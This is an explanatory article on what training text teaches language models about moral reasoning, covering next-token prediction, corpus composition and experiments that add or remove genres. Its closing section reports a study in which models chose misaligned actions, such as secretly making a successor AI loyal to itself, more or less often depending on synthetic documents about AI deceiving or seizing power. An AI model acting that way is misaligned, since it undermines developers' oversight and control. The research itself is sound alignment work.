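# What Text Corpora Teach Language Models about Human Moral Reasoning

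## How a language model learns from human writing

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model gets most of its abilities from its corpus, the text on which its developers train it. People wrote most of that text for other people, and it includes moral arguments, court judgments, scripture, novels and forum posts about a death in the family. A model can therefore write at length about guilt or bereavement although it has never made a promise and has no one to lose. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether such writing shows moral reasoning, the giving and weighing of considerations that support a moral judgement, and about whether text alone can give an understanding of grief or compassion. Both disputes depend on what the training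 procedure rewards.

### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Given some opening text, called the context, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To generate text, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and computes new probabilities for the token after that.

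Training applies the same operation to text that already exists. Nobody has to label anything, because the author has already written the next token. In the words of course slides by Waterloo NLP, "The text itself is the supervision." The measure of error is the loss (in full, cross-entropy loss), the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

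loss = −ln P(actual next token | preceding tokens)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss rises steeply as the probability falls towards zero. The training software computes the average loss over a batch of passages. It then works out which small change to each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them) would lower that average, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch.

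Suppose the corpus contains this invented passage:

> Before she died, Ruth's mother made her promise never to sell the house. Ruth sold it in the spring. When her brother congratulated her on the price, she smiled and felt ashamed.

If "ashamed" is a single token, a model that gives it a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0 at that point, and a model that gives it 0.4 has a loss of 0.92. These probabilities are illustrative, but multiplying the probability of the correct token by eight always lowers the loss by ln 8, or about 2.08.

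After "she smiled and felt", the next word could be "happy", "relieved", "tired" or many others, and a smile after a congratulation makes the pleasant ones more likely. The prediction improves if the model also uses the earlier facts that Ruth made a promise and that the sale broke it, and combines them with the pattern that praise for breaking a promise tends to hurt. A single passage has very little effect on training, but a corpus holds a vast number of passages in which someone's next word or act depends on what they owe, want or feel, and parameter settings that improve prediction across all of them lower the average loss.

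A simpler explanation for a good score is that the model has learned only that "promise", "died" and "ashamed" often appear together. Changing the story can distinguish the two explanations. If the mother releases Ruth from the promise on her last day, "promise" and "died" still appear, but "ashamed" should become less likely. A model that had learned only the association would still predict shame, and would incur a higher loss on text whose writers observed this difference. Given enough such text, training therefore favours tracking whether the promise still holds. Experiments are needed to determine how far any actual model has learned to do this.

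Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, built an early test of this dependence on the wider passage. They took extracts from unpublished novels and kept one only if two people in a row guessed its last word from the whole extract and ten guesses from the final sentence alone were all wrong. About one extract in 25 met both conditions, leaving 10,022. In one of them, a man explains his late marriage by a need for home comforts, and the final sentence is "After my dear mother passed away ten years ago now, I became", with "lonely" as the missing word. None of the language models the team tried exceeded 1% accuracy, though this result applies only to the small models of 2016, not to their successors. The test is less about feelings than this example suggests. In more than 80% of the extracts the answer appears earlier in the text, and almost half of the answers are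 proper names, so keeping track of who is present helps a lot.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that modelling other minds should help a language model predict text. Writers' beliefs, desires and intentions shape their words. A corpus contradicts itself constantly, but a single document mostly does not, so a good predictor needs to estimate who is writing and what that person believes and wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply this argument to fictional characters. They cite a story completed by an early-stage version of Claude, in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm one. They argue that the model has to represent what Linda does not know and what David wants in order to write this. Predicting text also involves representing emotion,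 since an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, as the AI company Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) observes.

None of this requires the model to share the states it predicts. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, not on whether the model felt anything. If the narrator of another novel sells the house and feels nothing, predicting "nothing" gives the lower loss. A model that took on every attitude it predicted would have to hold conflicting ones at once, such as a saint's and a swindler's. Marks and colleagues liken the model to an author, who must work out a character's psychology without being that character. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since human authors can draw on their own feelings. The loss formula leaves open whether the model feels anything, and Anthropic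 says its research on emotion concepts inside Claude does too.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a broad corpus. The resulting base model has no settled role of its own and continues a text in the same style, whether it is a sermon or a boast.

Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage on a smaller selected or specially written corpus. The term is recent, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists adding large amounts of synthetic data as one use of midtraining. The synthetic data relevant to moral questions consists of synthetic documents, which are texts that a model writes for a purpose, such as conveying an attitude.

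Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, then use preferences or rewards to make it more likely to give answers that people or automated judges rate highly. A model's politeness, its refusals and its tendency to list both sides of a dilemma may come partly from this stage.

The stages differ greatly in size. For the smaller version of the open model Olmo 3, developers used about 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining and another 50 billion to let it handle long documents, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion. Pretraining thus accounts for about 97% of the tokens. The proportions vary between models, and another open model in the same comparison had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining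 followed by 3.2 trillion of midtraining, including long documents. Token counts are a poor guide to influence, because the later stages directly target how the model answers. When an assistant responds kindly to a widow, that kindness might come from novels, synthetic documents or the raters. Researchers who want to isolate what ordinary writing contributes therefore study base models, or compare the same model before and after post-training.

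### Representations, probes and steering

Inside a model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which successive layers of computation revise using the surrounding text. A representation is the pattern of numbers that stands for a word, passage or concept. The list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021), which studies an early model called BERT, describes such a space as typically having hundreds of dimensions. Passages that the model treats alike lie near one another, and a difference in meaning can correspond to a direction in the space.

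Andreas generated 10,000 short documents by three kinds of author. One kind believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. A small network learned to predict these documents without labels for the kind of author. Andreas then used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's representations to test whether some piece of information can be read from them. The probe identified the kind of author from the network's representation of the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on unseen documents.

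Researchers can also steer a model by adding a pattern to its representations and observing how the output changes. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for authors of the first kind, the network produced their propositions 89% of the time. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for large models. Researchers average the representations of scenarios that involve a concept, subtract the average for scenarios that do not, and scale the difference to length one, which gives a direction v. During a later run, they replace a representation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the push.

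A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. Steering can show that a direction affects the output, but strong steering may put the model into states that ordinary text would never produce. Neither method shows that the model as a whole believes or values anything. Andreas's network, for example, had no view of its own about his toy world and contradicted itself from one document to the next.

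Yu and colleagues took their concepts from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into kinds. The usual list has five:

- care, which concerns suffering and harm
- fairness, which concerns cheating and unjust treatment
- loyalty, which concerns duties to one's family or group and their betrayal
- authority, which concerns respect for legitimate rank and tradition
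- sanctity, which concerns purity and degradation

Recent versions of the theory split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution). Rival theories include the view that all these concerns are forms of concern about perceived harm, so a model that matches the five-part scheme matches one of several accounts of human morality. Ruth's promise would fall mainly under loyalty, partly under care, and perhaps partly under authority.

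### Five things a model might get from text

Claims that a language model "knows right from wrong" run together several attainments. The table separates five and applies each to Ruth.

| Attainment | What it is | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what people approve | Information about the moral attitudes of some group | Predicting that most readers would disapprove of the sale |
| Moral judgement | A verdict that something is right, wrong, good or bad | "She should not have sold it" |
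| Moral reasoning | Giving and weighing the considerations that support a verdict | Setting the promise against, say, a debt that only the sale could pay |
| Moral understanding | Grasping why something is right or wrong, well enough to judge new cases for those reasons | Changing the verdict if the mother released Ruth, and keeping it if the sale fell on a Tuesday |
| A disposition to act | A stable tendency to behave in line with any of the above | An assistant keeping an undertaking to a user when breaking it would be easier |

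Next-token prediction most plainly rewards knowledge of what people approve of, which a model could have without sharing their views, just as a historian can report what the Victorians condemned without condemning it. Schramowski and colleagues claim only this kind of knowledge for BERT. They measured norms in the model that come from the people who wrote its training text, and stated that they were not trying to show that it could "understand" morality.

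Researchers can test the parts of moral reasoning separately. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, list four: identifying the morally relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing these against one another, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. A model might notice a promise and a debt but weigh them badly, or recommend an action that doesn't fit how it weighed them.

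Understanding is harder to establish, because a model may have read the standard dilemmas along with the commentary on them. In UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May, co-author of a paper in *Nature* with researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes moral performance, producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," he says. One test of competence is whether a model's answer changes when a morally relevant detail of a case changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. For example, lying to a spouse becomes acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the danger of relying on outputs alone as a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning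 without having stable commitments. Good answers usually count as evidence of competence in people, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) regards that inference as unsafe for models. Tests on unfamiliar variations make it safer, though philosophers dispute whether any pattern of correct answers would be enough.

Researchers in this field have not settled on a shared vocabulary. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which emphasizes conduct, whereas May emphasizes reasons. Conduct needs separate evidence. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) separates moral judgement from moral motivation (consistency between stated principles and actual outputs) and from carrying out a decision despite opposition. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined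 13 models and found that the justifications some of them stated did not match the actions they chose.

### Empathy and compassion

Terms for feeling need similar care. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels, as when Ruth's brother sees that her smile is forced. Affective empathy is feeling something oneself in response, as when her misery makes him miserable. Compassion is concern for another's suffering together with a motive to relieve it, as when he minds that she is suffering and wants to help. A swindler may read feelings very well and have no compassion, and a bystander may share a victim's distress so keenly that he walks away.

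Predicting the word "ashamed" takes something like cognitive empathy, so the training objective directly rewards that ability. It does not comparably reward affective empathy. Compassion is a mixed case, since post-training can make an assistant respond helpfully and reliably to distress, but whether this tendency includes any real concern is an open question. Part of the doubt is about grounding, the connection of words to perception, action or bodily feeling. A person learns what "ashamed" means partly by blushing, whereas a model trained only on text has to learn it from other words. Jurafsky and Martin take the moderate position that grounding could make models more powerful but that text alone is remarkably useful.

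### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study these questions with several methods, none of which can replace the others. Surveys of a corpus show what a model could have learned, but not what it did learn. Experiments that add or remove one kind of writing from the training data come closest to showing cause and effect. Researchers can also train models only on text from before a given year, or question one model in several languages, to see whether moral outputs follow the writing of a time or place, though periods and languages differ in much besides their morals. Probes test what a model represents, and steering tests whether that representation affects its output. Comparing a model before and after post-training helps show which stage of training produced a behaviour. Comparing a model's answers with people's measures agreement, which two very different processes can produce. Whether a system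 that passed all these tests would understand grief or have compassion depends partly on what those words mean, and the evidence on that point is philosophical argument.

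## What moral writing the training text contains

Most of the text in a modern pretraining corpus comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a foundation that copies web pages in bulk. A crawl doesn't come with a list of the topics it covers, and the developers of large open collections such as FineWeb and DCLM released them without a summary of what the pages are about.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) produced such a summary in *Organize the Web*. They drew up 24 topics and 24 formats (a page's style, purpose and venue) and gave every page one of each. A blog post about a family quarrel, for example, has the topic Social Life and the format Personal Blog. The team used language models to label about a million sample pages, trained two small classifiers to reproduce the labels, and ran the classifiers over 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text. Where the largest labelling model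 was confident, the classifiers agreed with it on 93.5% of pages for topic and 91.8% for format, so the shares are estimates.

The table gives the shares for the most relevant categories before and after two filters that developers use to select better pages. FineWeb-Edu keeps the pages that a model rates as most educational. DCLM-fasttext keeps the pages that most resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

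| Category | Web text | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Topic: Literature (includes philosophy) | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| Topic: Crime and Law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Topic: Social Life (family, friends, relationships) | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Format: Personal Blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Format: Comment Section (includes forums) | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
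| Format: Nonfiction Writing (essays, memoirs, obituaries) | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Format: Creative Writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Even a small percentage of a large corpus is a lot of text. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 1% is 100 billion tokens, or about 750,000 books of 100,000 words. Someone who read a book a day for seventy years would finish about 25,000. If the corpus had the proportions in the table's first column of figures, it would contain enough religious text to fill 3.6 million books and enough creative writing to fill 1.4 million.

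The categories are only a rough guide to moral content. A religious page may list service times, and a personal blog may be about knitting. The Literature category combines philosophy with literary criticism and linguistics, so there is no figure for ethics alone. Fiction takes the topic of its plot, so a short story about a divorce has the topic Social Life and the format Creative Writing. Every page has both a topic and a format, so the topic and format shares overlap and cannot be added. Wettig and colleagues found topic and format to be nearly independent for most pairs, so multiplying the two shares gives a rough estimate of how much text combines a given topic and format. By that estimate, comment threads about family, friends and relationships make up about 0.4% of web text, or 300,000 books' worth in the 10-trillion-token corpus.

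### What developers add and remove

Developers also add sources other than ordinary web pages. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of about 2 trillion tokens that researchers used at the chip maker NVIDIA. Web pages make up about 70% of it, while books (35 billion tokens) and scientific writing (33 billion) make up less than 2% each. The researchers also classified the pages in more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots and found law among the rarest subjects, so they recommend adding court opinions and academic papers.

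Filters then change the balance. In the experiment by Wettig and colleagues, each filter kept about 15% of the text. Given the shares in the table, FineWeb-Edu therefore kept about a quarter of the religious writing but only 4% of the writing on family, friends and relationships. Tuning the mixture to a benchmark can change the balance even more. When the team searched for the mix of topics that would most help a small model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving, the share for Social Life fell to 0.1%. Most leading companies do not disclose how they build their corpora, so outsiders cannot tell how much writing about private life the corpora contain.

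A filter that removes toxic pages will remove some careful reporting on cruelty along with the abuse. Parmar and colleagues found that pages on sensitive subjects, most of them news reports on topics such as war and protest, are often well written and also score high for toxicity.

Even a complete inventory of this writing would show only what a model could have learned. A million sermons that repeat one another may teach it less than a much smaller body of text, if predicting that text requires following an argument. Models also do not simply repeat what they have read. The case study in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced one model's moral answers to its training documents and found little direct copying.

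### Philosophy and law

Topic labels also don't show how a page handles a moral question. A case similar to Ruth's shows how genres differ. A son promises his dying mother that he will keep the family house, and two years later he sells it. The treatments below are invented, but each is typical of its genre.

A philosopher would state the premises. Suppose a promise binds because the person who received it has a claim on the promiser, and only that person can give up the claim. The mother is dead, so she can't. One writer might conclude that the son must keep the house for good, and another that the duty has lapsed because it is owed to nobody. A third might object to both and ask whether the mother would have released him had she known about his debts. Philosophical writing comes closest to setting out moral reasoning step by step, because philosophers state each consideration and raise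 objections to it. There isn't much of this writing, though. It is one part of a topic that makes up 4.9% of web text, plus some share of the academic papers that developers add. Its cases are also unusual, because philosophers often design them to distinguish between theories.

A court would need a narrower question. Suppose the mother's will left the son the house "trusting that he will keep it in the family". The judges must decide whether those words impose a legal duty or only record a hope. The majority sets out the facts, compares the wording of earlier wills and concludes that the words record only a hope. A dissenting judge finds a duty, relying on a letter in which the son accepted the house on that condition. Both sides must give reasons that a later court could apply to another family.

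Court opinions are a large public record of people applying general rules to particular facts and disagreeing in writing about the result. They are an imperfect guide to morals, since a son may win his case and still have wronged his mother. Most people learn about the law through news reports, which leave out much of the reasoning behind the verdict.

### Religious writing

Religious writing often has two layers, a short authoritative text and a long argument about how to live by it. The commandment to honour one's father and mother, for example, does not mention specific matters such as houses, so commentators work out how it applies to them. The rabbis of the Talmud held that the duty continues after a parent's death, and Jewish law treats vows as binding but has a procedure for releasing people from them. A Christian preacher might weigh a son's promise against what he owes his own children.

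Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to treating religion as a source of principles that developers can extract. In ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), an Associated Press story from October, he says that scholars have for decades rejected the idea of religion as a set of rules separable from the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways believers live. The idea of religion as rules suits religions built on scripture, by which he ultimately means the Abrahamic ones. A developer who relies on it will favour those traditions and distort others, above all faiths whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. In the son's case, what matters to the family might be that they gather in the house each year on the day she died, which no list of principles about promises would include.

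Keane's criticism of how AI companies seek moral guidance from religion applies only partly to a corpus. A web crawl contains parish newsletters, funeral notices and quarrels about observance as well as scripture, so it records some of the practice that a rule book omits. But a tradition passed on mainly through ritual and speech leaves less text, and filtering the crawl cannot add what is missing.

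Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Critics reply that traditions contradict one another. In the case of the house, if half of humanity thinks the son must keep it and half thinks he may sell, there is no average for him to act on. Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah, speaking at the Vatican, was more modest. He said that a laboratory cannot answer such questions and that religious traditions have considered them for millennia. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the company has held discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups to hear from people who see the world differently. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who attended one meeting, told the Associated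 Press that the engagement with religion was rigorous. But Keane doubts whether advice can convey what matters in a religion, however carefully a company listens.

### Fiction

A novelist can describe an act without judging it. The son tells the estate agent that the roof is failing and notices that he has rehearsed the sentence. He clears every room except the one with his mother's coat in it. Thirty years later his daughter asks where he grew up, and he names the town but not the street. The narrator need not mention a promise in any of these scenes, but a reader who has forgotten it will misunderstand them. Fiction shows motives from inside, including motives a character hides from himself, and it can follow the consequences of an act for as long as the author likes.

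Creative Writing, which covers stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, makes up only 1.9% of web text. The FineWeb-Edu filter lowers that share to 1.3%, and the DCLM-fasttext filter raises it to 5.4%. A corpus's book collection adds more fiction, though it may include nonfiction too. Novelists choose events for the story's sake, so betrayals and deathbeds are probably more common in fiction than in most lives. Only experiments that add or remove fiction can show whether a model learns anything from it that it wouldn't learn from other genres.

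### Personal writing and the verdicts of strangers

Personal Blog is the largest of the 24 formats, at 22.9% of web text. On a blog or a support forum, the son writes in the first person, without a plan or a thesis to defend. He may say that the care-home bills took everything, that his sister has stopped calling, and that he drove past the house last week and saw the new owners had cut down the pear tree. Readers answer with advice, sympathy or stories of their own.

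The largest known collection of everyday dilemmas is "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers to judge it. Commenters usually give their verdict as a short code, "NTA" (not the asshole) or "YTA" (you're the asshole), followed by their reasons. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 of these posts and 11 million comments. People read a sample and identified 29 types of dilemma, then a classifier trained on 5,090 hand-labelled posts sorted the rest. Broken promises appear in 9.0% of the posts, or about 33,000.

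On average, 31% of the verdicts go against the person being judged. The figure is 45% for cheating and 43% for deliberate misrepresentation, but only 24% for failing to do what someone close expected. Each comment also pairs a judgement with a reason, so a model that learns to predict such threads practises producing reasons to fit a given verdict, which is a different skill from weighing reasons to reach a verdict.

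Reddit's users are young, with 44% aged 18 to 29, so Yudkin and colleagues checked their results against a representative sample of 510 Americans. The frequency of each type of dilemma on the forum correlated at 0.73 with its frequency in the sample (1 would be a perfect correlation), and the harshness of the judgements correlated at 0.68. This is good evidence that the forum resembles American life in these respects, but not evidence about other countries. The forum's format also tends to leave out acts that are extreme or plainly wrong.

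Moral concerns differ a good deal between online venues. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) reports figures for two collections of posts that readers labelled by moral foundation. In a set of everyday dilemmas from Reddit, at least one reader saw a concern with care in 37% of posts and with authority in 10%. In tweets about the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, the figures were 33% for care and 66% for authority.

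### What the text leaves out

Kept promises, small kindnesses and temptations that pass mostly go unrecorded, so a corpus overrepresents trouble relative to ordinary decency. A son who keeps the house as he promised, for example, has nothing to post about. Much of moral life is also spoken. *Conversation Analysis and genre theory* describes reproaches, compliments, complaints, proverbs and gossip as forms in which people negotiate right and wrong. A crawler won't collect an aunt's remark at the funeral about "some people" and their promises, though it might affect the son more than any essay.

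People seldom use moral terms when they write or talk. For *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) asked Americans how much of their conversation touches on morality, and the average estimate was 21.5%. Trained readers then labeled 50,961 transcribed snippets of daily speech, which a phone app had recorded at random moments from 542 other people, and found moral content in only 4.7%. In a computer analysis of 111,886 Facebook posts, 2.2% had moral content. The people recorded included cancer patients with their partners and adults who had just separated from a spouse, who almost certainly faced moral questions.

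One explanation is that people raise moral matters without naming them. The mother who asks from her hospital bed whether the gutters are all right may be asking about the promise. Children hear indirect moral lessons early. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* notes that parents often tell a child that something is dirty without voicing any moral concern, yet adults who read such remarks considered them morally relevant. A count of moral words would miss these cases. When Yudkin and colleagues ran a dictionary of moral-foundation terms over the forum posts, its scores barely correlated with several types of dilemma, including misrepresentation and betraying a secret.

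Passages can also contain moral words without making a moral argument. For *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) used a list of about 3,000 morally charged words to collect 11,503 German passages from seven genres, including parliamentary debates, newspaper court reports and letters to the editor. They then looked for moralizations, which are passages that invoke a moral value to support a demand, such as "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals." A report that researchers collected data on child poverty doesn't count, although it contains a morally charged term. In most of the collection, only 18% of passages were moralizations. The share was 45% in the portion where experts rechecked passages first labeled neutral, so the count depends heavily on how closely someone reads. Nearly half of the demands were implicit, as when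 a writer notes that women still earn less than men and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion.

People who cannot write, have no internet access or prefer not to discuss their families in public appear in a corpus only when others describe them. Language also affects what is included. *One Model, Many Morals* notes that English is extensively represented in pretraining corpora. It makes up about two thirds of the non-code text in NVIDIA's corpus, for which Parmar and colleagues list news, books and scientific writing only in English. Text in other languages came from web pages and from parallel texts, which pair passages with their translations. Such a corpus might include a Polish son's dilemma from a Polish web page, but probably not a Polish novel about him.

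Researchers' tools have the same bias. Skórski reports that collections of text with moral labels are almost all in English and that nobody had released one for any Slavic language. Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *MFTCXplain*, labelled 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. Passages expressing respect for authority made up about 15% of the Persian words and 1% of the Italian. This difference may not be cultural, because the tweets came from separate collections on different subjects. The Portuguese tweets, for example, all date from the resignation of a Brazilian justice minister.

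## Experiments that add or remove a kind of writing

To find out how one kind of writing affects a model, researchers train two models that differ only in their training text and compare them. For example, one corpus might include novels where the other has the same amount of some other text. If the rest of the training is the same, any difference too large to be chance comes from that substitution. These experiments are expensive, so most use small models, and few measure anything about morality.

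### Novels against an encyclopedia

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two BERT models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Each model had about 110 million parameters and was trained on 2 billion words. The first was trained only on Wikipedia. For the second, 500 million words of novels replaced a quarter of the Wikipedia text. They took the novels from the website Smashwords to match an older collection that covers popular genres such as romance and fantasy.

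On Wikipedia articles that neither model had seen, the Wikipedia-only model correctly guessed 65% of the hidden words and the mixed model 63%, as expected, since the mixed model had read less Wikipedia. But the mixed model did better on about thirty words and symbols, including eight pronouns (among them "you", "she" and "them") and the words "know", "want", "could", "would", "something", "nothing" and "asks". The mixed model did worse on some first names, such as "Michelle" and "Ronnie".

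Roland and So infer from this list that novels improved the model's handling of people who persist through a passage, because "she" makes sense only to a reader who has kept track of who she is, whereas a name seems to refer to somebody outside the text. They also connect the words for possibility with speech. In the test articles, "wouldn't" and "couldn't" appeared only inside quotation marks, which suggests that the model had learned to associate reasoning about what might happen with one person addressing another. But the list also includes "scorer" and the pound sign, which have no obvious connection with novels.

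In the passage about Ruth, who sold the house she had promised to keep, this improvement would help a model predict "her" and "she", but nothing in the list suggests it would help it predict "ashamed".

The gap was much wider on novels that neither model had seen, where the Wikipedia-only model guessed 54% of the words and the mixed model 66%. The average loss fell from 2.38 to 1.66, so the mixed model typically gave the right word about twice the probability. Roland and So then ranked passages by how much training on novels had improved the predictions, and read the top passage from each of fifty authors. Every passage had several characters, and nearly all came from a turning point in the story. In one, a man beside a hospital bed clenches his jaw, and the woman in the bed recognises that he wants to argue. The researchers conclude that the model had learned how characters infer one another's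 intentions and act on them. But it may have learned only the typical vocabulary of such passages. Quarrels and embraces are rare in an encyclopedia, so learning that vocabulary would be enough to make the model improve most on these scenes.

Each model also generated fifty sentences. The Wikipedia-only model wrote about election dates, bird nests and chart positions. About half of the mixed model's sentences contained dialogue, including this one: "because i blame you," i promised, "for dating people and killing the culprits." The sentence has a speaker, someone to blame and a reason, but the reason is nonsense. A model this small can learn the form of a moral accusation without understanding what deserves blame.

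A more basic limit is that the experiment compared novels only with Wikipedia. Forum threads, letters and film scripts are also full of "you" and "would", and might have produced the same improvement. The experiment shows that half a billion words of fiction changed what the model predicted about persons and speech, but not that the change required fiction.

### The case for fiction, and what researchers have tested

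In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, Elkins (2026) gives reasons to expect novels to improve more than a model's handling of pronouns. Fiction often shows what someone feels, what they do as a result, how other people respond, and how that response affects what the person feels. Many other genres report only the outcome or analyse it afterwards. A novel could show that fear of debt led the son to sell his dead mother's house, that his sister stopped calling, and that her silence made him start defending the sale to himself. Elkins adds that characters in novels often discover they have misjudged someone, that each knows only part of what the others think, and that they say one thing while thinking another.

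Very little of this has direct experimental support. Roland and So's results fit the claim about characters with partial knowledge of one another, but their evidence comes from predicting more novels. Elkins cites the NoCha test, in which models judge claims about whole books. Models got 59.8% right when a single sentence could settle the claim and 41.6% when the claim required evidence from across the book. The test measures how well models read novels, but the argument is about what a model gains from having read them.

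The behaviour of AI companies is weak evidence too. In internal messages disclosed in a copyright case, someone at Meta called books "actually more important than web data". But about two thirds of the titles in Books3, one of the collections Meta used, are nonfiction, and Elkins concedes that the court record does not show whether fiction itself improved anything. She also grants that scientific papers record corrected errors and that ethnographies describe complicated social lives. A fair test would be to train one model on novels and another on the same number of words of biography and memoir, then ask both why people acted as they did in unfamiliar, real situations.

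An older Norwegian experiment did separate novels from other books. The government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, and the National Library had digitised nearly every book in Norwegian. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a corpus without publishers' books and newspapers, then trained copies of it for 10,000 more steps on different selections of that material. They compared the copies with the original on 28 language tasks, including translation, summarising and common-sense questions. Newspapers raised the average score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%. Novels were the only selection that lowered it, by 1.40%, although the copy trained on them wrote the most varied text.

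The original model had no further training, so the gains from newspapers and nonfiction may come partly from additional training of any kind. The novels also contained only 5.3 billion words, compared with 12.4 billion for nonfiction, so training for the same number of steps probably repeated each novel more often. More importantly for Elkins's argument, the tasks did not test the abilities that novels might plausibly improve. The tasks closest to morality concerned social bias and common misconceptions. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of plot understanding and creative writing before anyone judges what fiction contributes.

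### Scripture, law and personal writing

There is even less evidence about the other kinds of moral writing. No published experiment seems to have removed scripture, law or personal writing from a large corpus and then tested the moral judgement of a model trained on the rest.

The experiment closest to this report's subject is in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), which covers 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. The team trained some of them on versions of the Pile with documents from different domains removed. The Pile is a collection that keeps its 22 sources separate, including books, legal texts and online forums. The team measured how well the models answered questions from 30 datasets and how often they produced toxic text, which an automated classifier scores as profane, insulting or threatening. Books and varied web pages improved the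 answers most, but they also increased toxic output most. Books were the most toxic domain in the collection, though also one of high quality.

Toxicity is a poor proxy for morality because toxicity classifiers also flag writing that depicts cruelty in order to condemn it. A model trained without such writing might produce fewer threats but also be less able to explain why threats are wrong. Longpre and colleagues had no measure that could separate these effects.

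One obstacle to the missing experiment is money. Each model in the AI-behaviour experiment described below took about 20,000 hours on a high-end H100 chip. Another obstacle is that moral writing is hard to separate from the other writing that repeats and discusses it. Deleting every Bible from a corpus would leave the commandments in sermons, novels and newspaper columns, and a corpus without court opinions would still contain thousands of accounts of trials. The experiment would therefore measure what the original texts add to everything people have written about them.

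### Text about how AI behaves

Researchers have had clearer results when they wrote the text themselves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model behaves worse because its corpus is full of stories and warnings about AI behaving badly. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI.

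The team trained one model on the unaltered web text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI, along with hostile accounts of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained two more on the unaltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and the other's described AI systems that face the same temptations and resist them. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

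The team then addressed each model as an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, the one that served aims its developers would not want. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

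| Text about AI in the corpus | Situations the documents covered | Situations they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

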